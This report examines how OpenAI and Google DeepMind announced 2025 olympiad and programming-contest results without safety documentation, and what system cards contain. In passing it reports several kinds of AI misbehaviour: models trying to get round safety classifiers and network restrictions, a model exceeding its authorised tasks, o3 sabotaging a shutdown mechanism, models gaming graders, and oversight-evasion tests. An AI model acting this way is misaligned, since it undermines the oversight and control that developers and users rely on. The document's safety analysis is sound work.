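# AI models announced through competition results without safety documentation

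## What system cards are and when developers publish them

A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, how the developer tested its safety, what risks the tests found and what safeguards limit those risks. Google calls its version a model card. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, either to everyone or to a selected group outside the company. In July and September 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results at two student competitions, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the entrants in the programming contest, had been publicly available with a system card since August. The other models or model versions behind the results were not publicly available, and the companies published no system card for them at the time.

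### Reasoning models and test-time compute

The contest entrants were reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. To make one, a developer takes a language model already trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text and trains it further with reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and has it make several attempts, say sixteen. Each attempt is a long stretch of working, called the "chain of thought", followed by an answer, and an automatic grader scores it. If four of the sixteen are correct, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make working like that in the four more probable and working like that in the other twelve less so. This repeats over many problems. OpenAI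 (2025) describes o3 and o4-mini as products of "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that such models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

The method's grader rewards only what it can measure, so a model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, which matters for safety. For this reason OpenAI now measures what it calls metagaming, in which the model's written reasoning shifts from the task to how the model might be graded, rewarded or monitored.

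Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by increasing test-time compute, the computation the model uses to answer. More of it can mean a longer chain of thought, or many attempts at the same problem from which the system picks one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10% and twenty attempts, that is about 88%. Real gains are smaller, because attempts by one model tend to make the same mistakes and the system has to pick out the right attempt, but they can still be large. When OpenAI first showed o3, in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. A score therefore depends on both the model and the amount of computation it used, and an announced score may reflect more computation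 than any customer will ever get.

### Many versions at once

AI developers of any size have many models that the public has never seen. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies, called snapshots or checkpoints, along the way. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model could do if it did not refuse. Meanwhile, other teams try different training recipes, and work on the next generation has usually begun before the current one goes on sale.

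These versions can differ in ways that bear on risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a case from November 2026, when Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5.2, a variant of what it called Model 3. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, had examined an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research referred to a different model, the internal Model 4. Some versions are never released. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in those tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform.

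A system card normally describes the version of a model that the developer releases. Unless otherwise noted, the results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on.

### What a current card contains

The Opus 5 card, dated 24 July 2026, is a fair example of a system card and is more than 190 pages long. Its long capabilities chapter covers coding, mathematics, computer use, office work and medicine. One subsection, about a page long, gives the model's result on the 2026 IMO problems as one entry among dozens. In 2025, developers published standalone announcements for results like this.

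The dangerous-capability evaluations come before the capabilities section and test whether a model could give serious help with, for instance, biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Anthropic compares the model with thresholds set beforehand in its safety framework, the written policy that specifies which tests and safeguards each level of capability requires. The lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known kinds of weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the few specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past CB-1, though it says nobody can be fully confident of this, and judges that it has not reached CB-2. The company also reports five sets of cyberattack tests. Opus 5 was better than its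 predecessor at finding software flaws, but far behind Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model with restricted access, at exploiting them.

The alignment assessment takes up about forty pages and tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends, including when it has an opportunity to cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions. Anthropic ran automated audits of the model's behaviour, reviewed training data, analysed the model's internal workings and monitored its use by the company's own staff. The results were good overall, but they included a "surprising number" of confident answers when the model was in fact unsure. Unflattering findings like this are a large part of a card's value to outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Opus 5.5, reports that without the extra safeguards of the commercial product, the model refused malicious requests in agent tasks less often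 than any other model in the comparison.

The card covers safeguards separately. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempted from them, a bounty for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the parameters that make up the model). The card also has a chapter on the model's welfare, which readers of most other developers' cards would not expect.

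Companies do most of the testing themselves, but outside groups do some of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran both cyber and alignment tests on Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design as outside testers of a later Claude model. According to the contents list of the Astra card, OpenAI used the Institute and Apollo Research for alignment tests.

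A system card does not certify that a model is safe. According to Help Net Security, suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the output of the models Anthropic released in November 2026 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests six days later, and on 22 September corrected a set of health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

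### From training to release

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and different people have access to it at each stage. During training, the developer changes the model's parameters, and only researchers and automated tests interact with it. Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff or systems use the model for practical work, such as writing the company's code. In a limited release, the developer gives selected outsiders access, and in a full release anyone may use the model, free or for a fee. The stages overlap, since a company can keep training one variant while its engineers work with another.

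Developers can also set conditions on internal deployment. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before making it broadly available inside the company as a coding agent, and then restricted its deployment for an initial period. Developers often publish a full system card with a limited release. OpenAI published one for the GPT-5.6 models during a preview, before their wider release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model, Fable for general use and Mythos with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

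Anthropic's stated practice is to publish a card "alongside each model release", and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page presents its reports as accounts of how "deployed models" perform. Safety documents thus usually became due at release. The voluntary pledges that the large developers signed in 2023 and 2024 also supported this timing, the first by referring expressly to public releases. There are also practical reasons to wait for release. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access. Many safeguards, especially classifiers, are part of the product and may not be finished until the product is. Results from a snapshot taken midway through training can also be out of date within weeks.

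These reasons fit misuse by customers much better than harm a model causes on its developer's own machines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra even inside the company, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to act autonomously. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5 card that, while staff were using the model before its release, monitoring caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The rate is low and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but the disclosure came with the release, after the behaviour had occurred. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 (November 2026), which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls Astra the first model the company is "deploying externally"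 to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether some internal model had met the threshold earlier.

### Announcements that ran ahead of the documents

A developer can make a capability announcement, a public statement of what a model can do, before releasing the model. Google DeepMind made one in July 2024, reporting that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. They scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems by hand into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and some of the solutions took up to three days of computation. The announcement described methods and scores, and no model card for AlphaProof seems to have accompanied it. This was a minor omission because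 AlphaProof produced only formal proofs, which left almost nothing to test for help with biological weapons.

OpenAI previewed o3, a general-purpose model, on 20 December 2024 with results in mathematics, programming and the ARC-AGI puzzles, and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. It published the system card nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025, when it released the model. The card was the first that OpenAI issued under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, and it reported that o3 did not reach the High threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. These findings did not strictly describe the model previewed in December, because the o3 that customers received was a different version from the one that had produced the ARC-AGI scores.

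The better-known disputes of spring 2025 concerned models already on the market. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no model card on 9 April, a week after a spokesperson had told them that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an AI governance expert called the eventual card "meager". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a "frontier" model and did not need one. Critics accused the companies of going back on their pledges. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* records the reply that the 2023 pledge did not specifically require a card to be released with the model, but objects that for weeks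 nobody outside Google could tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had dangerous capabilities.

In those cases the models had already been released, which is when developers usually publish a system card, and the dispute was over whether Google and OpenAI had met that expectation. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it had not yet released the model, so by industry custom no card was late. Outsiders were also less able to test the model themselves. In May 2025, once o3 was on sale, the research group Palisade Research reported that in its own tests the model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, as Goldman relates. In December 2024 only researchers whom OpenAI chose to admit could have run such a test.

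## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced in 2025

### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students that began in 1959. More than 100 countries send teams of up to six. Contestants work alone, with only pen and paper, on six problems split evenly over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. To get all seven, a contestant must write a complete proof, which may run to several pages. About half the contestants win a medal, and roughly 8% win gold.

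*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes how graders, called coordinators, mark the proofs. They follow confidential marking schemes, listen to each team leader's arguments on behalf of the students, and confer with one another so that similar work gets the same mark.

The first problem of 2025, the easiest of the six, is an example of the task. The points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b at most n + 1 form a triangle with n points along each side. The contestant has to cover every point with n different lines. A line is "sunny" if it is parallel to none of the triangle's sides, and the problem is to find how many of the lines can be sunny when n is at least 3. The boundary of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them. If n is greater than 3, n such lines cover too few boundary points,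 at most 2n, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a triangle with n − 1 points along each side, covered by n − 1 lines, with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, where checking the cases shows that 0, 1 or 3 lines can be sunny.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast with 630 contestants, and a gold medal required 35 points. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, shortly after the closing ceremony, in a series of posts on X by its researcher Alexander Wei. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced much of the text in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei wrote that an "experimental reasoning LLM" (large language model) had solved five of the six problems for 35 points. He said the model read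 the official problem statements and worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked the proofs independently and then had to agree on every score. Wei also put the proofs online.

Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that their model had solved as many problems as OpenAI's and also scored 35 points. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer on a hard question. Unlike the company's silver-medal systems of 2024, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score and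 said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

Both models failed on problem 6. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a post that borrows Google's title, notes that six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it and another 55 got partial marks. OpenAI's model offered no solution, and Wei later told Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that this was progress, because current models often fail to recognise when they do not know something. Twenty-six students outscored the two models, five of them with perfect scores.

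### How strong the evidence was

Google's result was better verified than OpenAI's because its graders had also marked student scripts on the same problems. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator, wrote in the forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025) that he did not think any of the 91 coordinators on the Sunshine Coast had assessed OpenAI's scripts. In late June, before the contest, he had said in the same thread that proper marking required IMO coordinators rather than the developer's own graders. He also wanted any model that made many attempts to select its own submission, so that staff could not pick the best of a hundred.

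Google's announcement ends with a note that the IMO had confirmed the answers but had not validated the system, the process or the underlying model. Dolinar said on closing day that the IMO could not vouch for any of the companies' methods, "including the amount of compute used or whether there was any human involvement". In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking one or two graders for an opinion is not the olympiad's marking process. This grader and the coordinator quoted earlier both describe AI company employees approaching graders with laptops during the closing celebrations to have solutions marked on the spot, though neither names the company. The criticism may not apply to Google's result, which Dolinar publicly confirmed, but it shows how loosely a company could use the term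 "official grading".

The proofs themselves are easier to verify, because anyone can read them. OpenAI's were written in a terse style, for which Wei apologised, and some mathematicians found them very hard to follow. The research institute Epoch AI looked closely at both sets and reported in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the models solved all five problems without a logical gap. On problem 1, both models needed paragraphs of algebra to remove a side line, a step that a human solution covers in a sentence.

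Epoch AI was less impressed by the ability the scores showed. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is very easy for an olympiad problem and 50 is what he calls "brutal". The five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below. Google had already reported in May that Deep Think could solve a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. On this view, the gold medals mainly showed reliability, since each model had one submission per problem and got five proofs completely right.

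That was still well beyond what the public could get from an ordinary product. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.5% of the available points on the same exam, against about 83% for the two gold-medal models. The lower figure comes from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems. The model scored 31.5% even though MathArena had it produce 32 solutions for each answer and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI also mentions a UCLA professor's claim to have reached gold level with Gemini 2.5 Pro using an elaborate set of prompts and no further training. Nobody had independently verified the claim at the time, but if it is right, part of the gap between public and unreleased models came from how people used them.

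### The programming contest

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a competition for university teams. At its world finals, teams have five hours for 12 problems and submit programs that a judge accepts or rejects, with no partial credit. Teams can submit again after a rejection, which the IMO does not allow, and are ranked by how many problems they solve and how quickly. The 2025 finals took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September, with 139 teams. The top four won gold medals, and the best team solved 11 problems.

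Both companies published their results on 17 September. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems. It competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems in the first 45 minutes and the other two within three hours. Its combined time of 677 minutes would have put it second among the university teams.

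One of the ten was Problem C, which no university team solved. It concerns a network of ducts that carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the program must find the setting that fills all the reservoirs soonest. There are infinitely many settings, so the program cannot try them all. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of values, it finds the best duct setting with a standard technique called dynamic programming. It then uses the minimax theorem, a result about problems in which one side maximises what the other minimises, to reduce the problem to finding the values that constrain the flow most. These values lie at the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve, and the program finds them by repeatedly narrowing the range. Gemini produced this solution within half an hour.

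OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said the company entered a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specifically for the contest. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, each on the system's first submission. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* adds that OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF as the students and had the same five hours, and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions alongside theirs.

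GPT-5, which anyone could already use, wrote eleven of the twelve solutions in OpenAI's September result. The unreleased model wrote the other one and chose every submission. The score alone does not show how much those choices mattered. If GPT-5 wrote several programs for a problem and only one was correct, choosing that program was a large part of solving it.

The models could run code in this contest. Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI confirmed ten days later that its models could compile and test their programs in an isolated environment without internet access. Google's entry used several copies of Gemini as agents. Each proposed a solution, ran tests in a terminal and then revised its work based on all the attempts. As with the IMO, Google noted that the organisers had confirmed the solutions but had not validated the system or the model behind them.

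OpenAI had two other contest results that summer. In July one of its models came second to a human programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. OpenAI also reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the IMO for school students. According to The Decoder, the models that competed at the ICPC had also achieved the gold-level results at the mathematics and informatics olympiads.

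### What the companies said about method

OpenAI stressed that it had not built the model specifically for mathematics. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. His colleague Noam Brown wrote, in posts that Willison also reproduced, that the team had developed techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check. Proofs are one example, because an automatic grader can compare a numerical answer with the correct one but cannot reliably mark a five-page proof. If OpenAI had found a way to reward good work without an automatic check, the method might work for many other kinds of tasks. The company did not publish the method, so outsiders could not verify Brown's claim.

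The small team of Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu began preparing for the olympiad only a few months beforehand. Hsu told Scientific American that towards the end they increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, which led to surprising gains. When Wei marked the resulting proofs on an internal test set, a gold medal began to look possible.

"General-purpose" can describe the training method or the resulting model. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), a forum discussion among mathematicians, Andy Jiang gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by a general method but could play only Go. He suspected that OpenAI had tuned its model to the IMO and said he would believe otherwise if the company published a paper. OpenAI's public statements support part of his suspicion. Brown acknowledged that the work involved collecting and training on high-quality mathematical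 data, though he said the data would go into future models as well. But Aidan McLaughlin, another OpenAI researcher, said the company had given the model no IMO-specific context.

Google disclosed more about its specialised preparation. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the team had given this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. The model also had access to a curated set of good solutions to mathematics problems, and its instructions included general hints on approaching IMO questions. It used what Google calls parallel thinking, exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. The Decoder later added a statement by Vinay Ramasesh of Google DeepMind that a Deep Think system without the IMO material or instructions achieved the same score. If so, these additions made little difference, but this too is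 a company researcher's account of an internal test.

Neither company said how much computation it had used. The time limit does not cap computation, since a hundred copies of a model running side by side through both IMO sessions would complete 900 hours of work in nine. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl noted that models often produce many solutions and submit the one they judge strongest, which she compared to letting several students work separately and hand in only the best attempt. The score of such a system is not comparable with that of one student, though the system may be legitimate as a product.

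### What they said about release

Wei wrote in the July announcement that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that the IMO model was an experimental research model and OpenAI did not plan to release "anything with this level of math capability for several months". This covered any model equally good at mathematics. He did not name the IMO model or give it a release date. Hsu later confirmed that the new techniques were not in GPT-5 and said that OpenAI hoped to build them into future models.

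OpenAI therefore told the public about a capability well before it would sell it. Brown presented this as a departure from normal practice. He wrote that people at leading AI companies usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but this result was so new that it had surprised many researchers at OpenAI. His point has some merit, because outsiders would have learned much later that a language model could write proofs at this level if the company had kept quiet until release. But the announcement did not cover the model's safety, and the experimental model still had not been publicly released when it appeared in the ICPC result in September.

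Google planned to reach customers sooner. It said in July that it would give a version of the Deep Think model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan. By the time of the ICPC announcement, Ultra subscribers could use what Lin and Cheng called a "lightweight version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which was different from the versions that had won medals. In early August, Epoch AI had tried the public Deep Think six times on an older olympiad problem that AlphaProof had failed to solve, and it got the problem wrong every time. Epoch AI pointed out that this was not the version that had won gold. The similar names made it easy to miss that subscribers were using a weaker model than the medal winners.

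### The dispute over timing

OpenAI published its IMO result at about 6 p.m. Queensland time on the day of the closing ceremony. *IMO 2025*, an account by one of the graders, says this was within an hour of the students receiving their medals and that they deserved attention for much longer. According to the same account, the announcement set off a rush by other companies, and much of the press coverage of the olympiad turned to AI.

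At the closing party that evening, Myers spoke to Ria van Huffel, the secretary general of the IMO. With her permission, he reported in Jiang's forum thread a general feeling among the jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the event. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers said he was not speaking for the IMO or its board. He also connected the episode with a wider habit of AI companies taking what they want. He mentioned that web scrapers had apparently overloaded the olympiad's scoring system, forcing the organisers to take down the public live scoreboard. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the early announcement "distasteful".

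A contributor to the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* alleged that the organisers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce its result immediately after the olympiad. Brown denied this. He said that a member of the IMO board had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had requested a later date. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, a formal proof language, but the company declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language. According to Brown, nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

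Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that Google had not announced its results on the Friday because it respected the IMO board's original request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received due recognition. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, said that companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed at a meeting on 16 July to hold their announcements until 28 July. Google published on 21 July, with permission.

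These accounts are compatible. The request for a longer wait seems to have gone to companies in the official arrangement, and OpenAI was outside it, as The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) also reports. On the public evidence, OpenAI kept its promise. It could still have asked the organisers what the other companies had agreed to, and because it chose to act alone, the first gold-medal claim to reach the public was the one that no IMO coordinator had checked. The coordinator who described the marking process says there were no formal rules for AI participation, so the IMO bears some responsibility for the confusion.

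### Tao's objection and what critics wanted disclosed

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a former IMO gold medallist, raised the main scientific objection in a post on Mastodon. He argued that a team that might struggle to win bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold if its leader changed the exam to suit the students. The students would still produce every submitted proof, but the leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form or let them use computers and textbooks. All six students might work together, with the leader steering them away from dead ends and submitting only the best solution. If nobody found a solution, the team could quietly withdraw.

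According to the companies, their 2025 IMO models had none of the extra days, computer tools or reference searches in this list. Google did give its model general hints and a collection of solutions, and the model explored several approaches in parallel. Quiet withdrawal is harder to assess. The olympiad publishes every student's score, even a zero, but a company that tested a model privately and did badly could keep the result private. Buzzard had worried about this before the contest. Because the number of attempts is unknown, the two successes are weaker evidence about AI systems in general than they would be if there had been only two attempts. They are still good evidence that these two systems could solve the problems.

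Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, without a controlled test whose method the competing teams had not chosen. He would not comment on any self-reported competition result "for which the methodology was not disclosed in advance". He added that his remarks were not about any single result, but OpenAI's result was self-reported and its method had not been disclosed in advance. Google had outside graders, which answers part of the objection, but it too explained its method only after the contest.

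Others made more detailed demands. In Asher's thread, Shreyas Srinivas asked OpenAI to publish the full experiment, including the computation and energy used, what OpenAI had taught the model, and how much back-and-forth had preceded the final proofs. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, called for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions.

The complaints from Tao, Myers, Buzzard and Srinivas concerned scientific verification and courtesy to the students, not whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or how the models behaved when given a chance to exceed their instructions. OpenAI could have satisfied nearly all of these critics without any safety testing if it had waited a week, used the IMO's coordinators and published its whole method in advance.

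## What safety information came with the 2025 results

None of the four announcements reported a safety test of the model that had competed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave scores and contest conditions, described their training methods in varying detail, and in most cases mentioned release plans. Readers had to look for the other information a system card normally contains in documents about other models, if any existed.

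In the table, "published" means the company or one of its researchers gave information, however brief, about the contest model itself. "Published for a related model" means the information covers only the version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that Google sold to subscribers, or GPT-5, which OpenAI entered in the programming contest alongside its experimental model. "Not found" means no public statement has been found.

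| Item | OpenAI, IMO (19 July) | Google, IMO (21 July) | OpenAI, ICPC (17 September) | Google, ICPC (17 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and lineage | Published in outline | Published in outline | Published in outline | Published in outline |
| Who had access | Not found | Published: some mathematicians and academics, from August | Published for a related model (GPT-5) | Published for a related model (Deep Think product) |
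| Internal deployment | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Not found | Published for a related model | Published for a related model | Published for a related model |
| Alignment assessment | Not found | Published for a related model, in part | Published for a related model | Published for a related model, in part |
| Safeguards | Not found | Published for a related model | Published for a related model | Published for a related model |
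| Outside safety testing | Not found | Published for a related model | Published for a related model | Published for a related model |
| Planned release | Published: nothing this strong for several months | Published: testers, then subscribers | Not found for the experimental model | Published in general terms |
| First related card | None identified | 0.4 months after | About 1.3 months before | 1.5 months before |

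A missing document does not show that a company skipped the tests. In April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still had no model card. Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind intends to evaluate any of its most powerful models that might show an exceptional jump in capability, and to assess risks before and during training "where appropriate". The gold-medal version of Gemini may well have had such tests, and OpenAI may have run its own on the experimental model, but outsiders had no way to find out.

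### The Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card

Google began selling Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August, eleven days after the olympiad announcement, and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) the same day. The card describes the extra training and the curated solutions in almost the same words as the July announcement, so the product and the gold-medal version seem to have shared much of their training. Google does not mention the gold-medal version in the card, even where it gives the product's score on the 2025 olympiad, 60.7%, which is bronze level.

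The card contains a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which Google ran because of what it called "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had tested before. Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold for each level and runs early-warning tests against it.

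Deep Think reached the alert threshold for the critical level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model at that level gives actors with few resources a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties than they would have without generative AI. Google had not decided whether Deep Think was at that level and wrote that further study was needed.

This finding came from several kinds of tests. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on three outside sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Google uses such questions mainly to rule out risk, since a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to help an attacker much. Specialists also graded its answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they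 did not consistently overcome the main obstacles to an attack. Google left open-ended tests on chemical weapons to outside testers.

The most important evidence came from fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside. They worked through specific attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged the model substantially more useful than web search for some steps. These were expert estimates, and no novices attempted any laboratory work. The experts also disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. Google stressed that a real attack needs restricted materials and specialised skills.

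Google released the product with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level. It trained and filtered the model to withhold dangerous answers, limited how many questions a user could ask, and had specialists review conversations flagged by automated monitoring. It could close the accounts of people who misused the model. An internal council reviewed the written safety argument before launch.

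The results in other areas were less worrying. In one suite of hacking exercises, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy tasks and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. A task counted as solved if any of ten or twenty attempts succeeded. Deep Think was above the alert threshold for helping human attackers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro already had been, but below the critical level. On five machine-learning research tasks, it did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

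The card covers only part of what a current system card would cover on alignment. Google tested whether the model could evade oversight. In one exercise, the model played a customer-support agent that could close more tickets by breaking company rules, provided the overseer did not notice. In others, it had to work out that it could edit the files that restricted its actions. Deep Think passed one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on awareness of its own situation, which Google considered too few to indicate a threat to human control. These exercises measure whether the model can evade oversight, but give little indication of how often it would try to in ordinary use. Outside testing of that was still under way when Google published the card.

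Google did not name its outside testers and had only interim results from them. It ran its own frontier safety tests on a preliminary implementation of Deep Think. This implementation used a slightly different thinking prompt from the product and different server settings for long outputs. Google believed these differences did not meaningfully affect its assessment. It made no such comparison with the gold-medal version.

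### The mathematicians' access

On launch day Logan Kilpatrick of Google announced that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now available to subscribers, but he quickly corrected this, saying the product was a faster variation (Willison, 2025). Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) explains that the olympiad model takes hours on a hard problem, which makes it impractical for everyday use. Google was giving that "official version" to a small group of mathematicians and academics and would use their feedback to improve the product.

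This amounted to a limited release of the gold-medal model, and the card Google published that day covered a different version. Google did not say how many people received the model, on what terms, or whether the app's filters and monitoring applied to them. A few invited mathematicians are unlikely to attempt a biological attack, so the danger from their access was probably small. But Google could have stated in a paragraph of the card that the group existed and which safeguards covered it.

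The mathematicians were testing the model's usefulness in research, and Google announced no safety role for them. An outside assessment, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, covered only mathematics and only the subscribers' version. Epoch AI ran the tests by hand in the app because Google offered no programming interface.

Google again entered an "advanced version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the September programming contest. Several copies of the model worked together as agents in this contest, but the August card contains no test of that arrangement. Lin and Cheng do not say whether this was the version the mathematicians had, or whether anyone outside Google could use it.

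### What OpenAI disclosed about its experimental model

OpenAI said less, and most of it came in posts and interviews by individual researchers. The most useful statement about the model's origins is in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said that the olympiad model came from the same reinforcement learning system as ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. ChatGPT agent ran on an earlier version built on an older base model. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent with a system card two days before the olympiad result. The table does not include this card as a related card, because the two models had different base models and the card came before the new techniques were public. In July, it was still the closest thing to a safety document for the olympiad model's family.

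The three researchers behind the result gave a longer account in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Noam Brown said that the system included a "multi-agent component", which let the model work on a problem in parallel, but that the team probably could not go into much detail. He added that they had already used the techniques in other systems or planned to. This leaves open whether OpenAI's staff already relied on a system with these methods for daily work. A system card with a section on internal deployment would settle that question.

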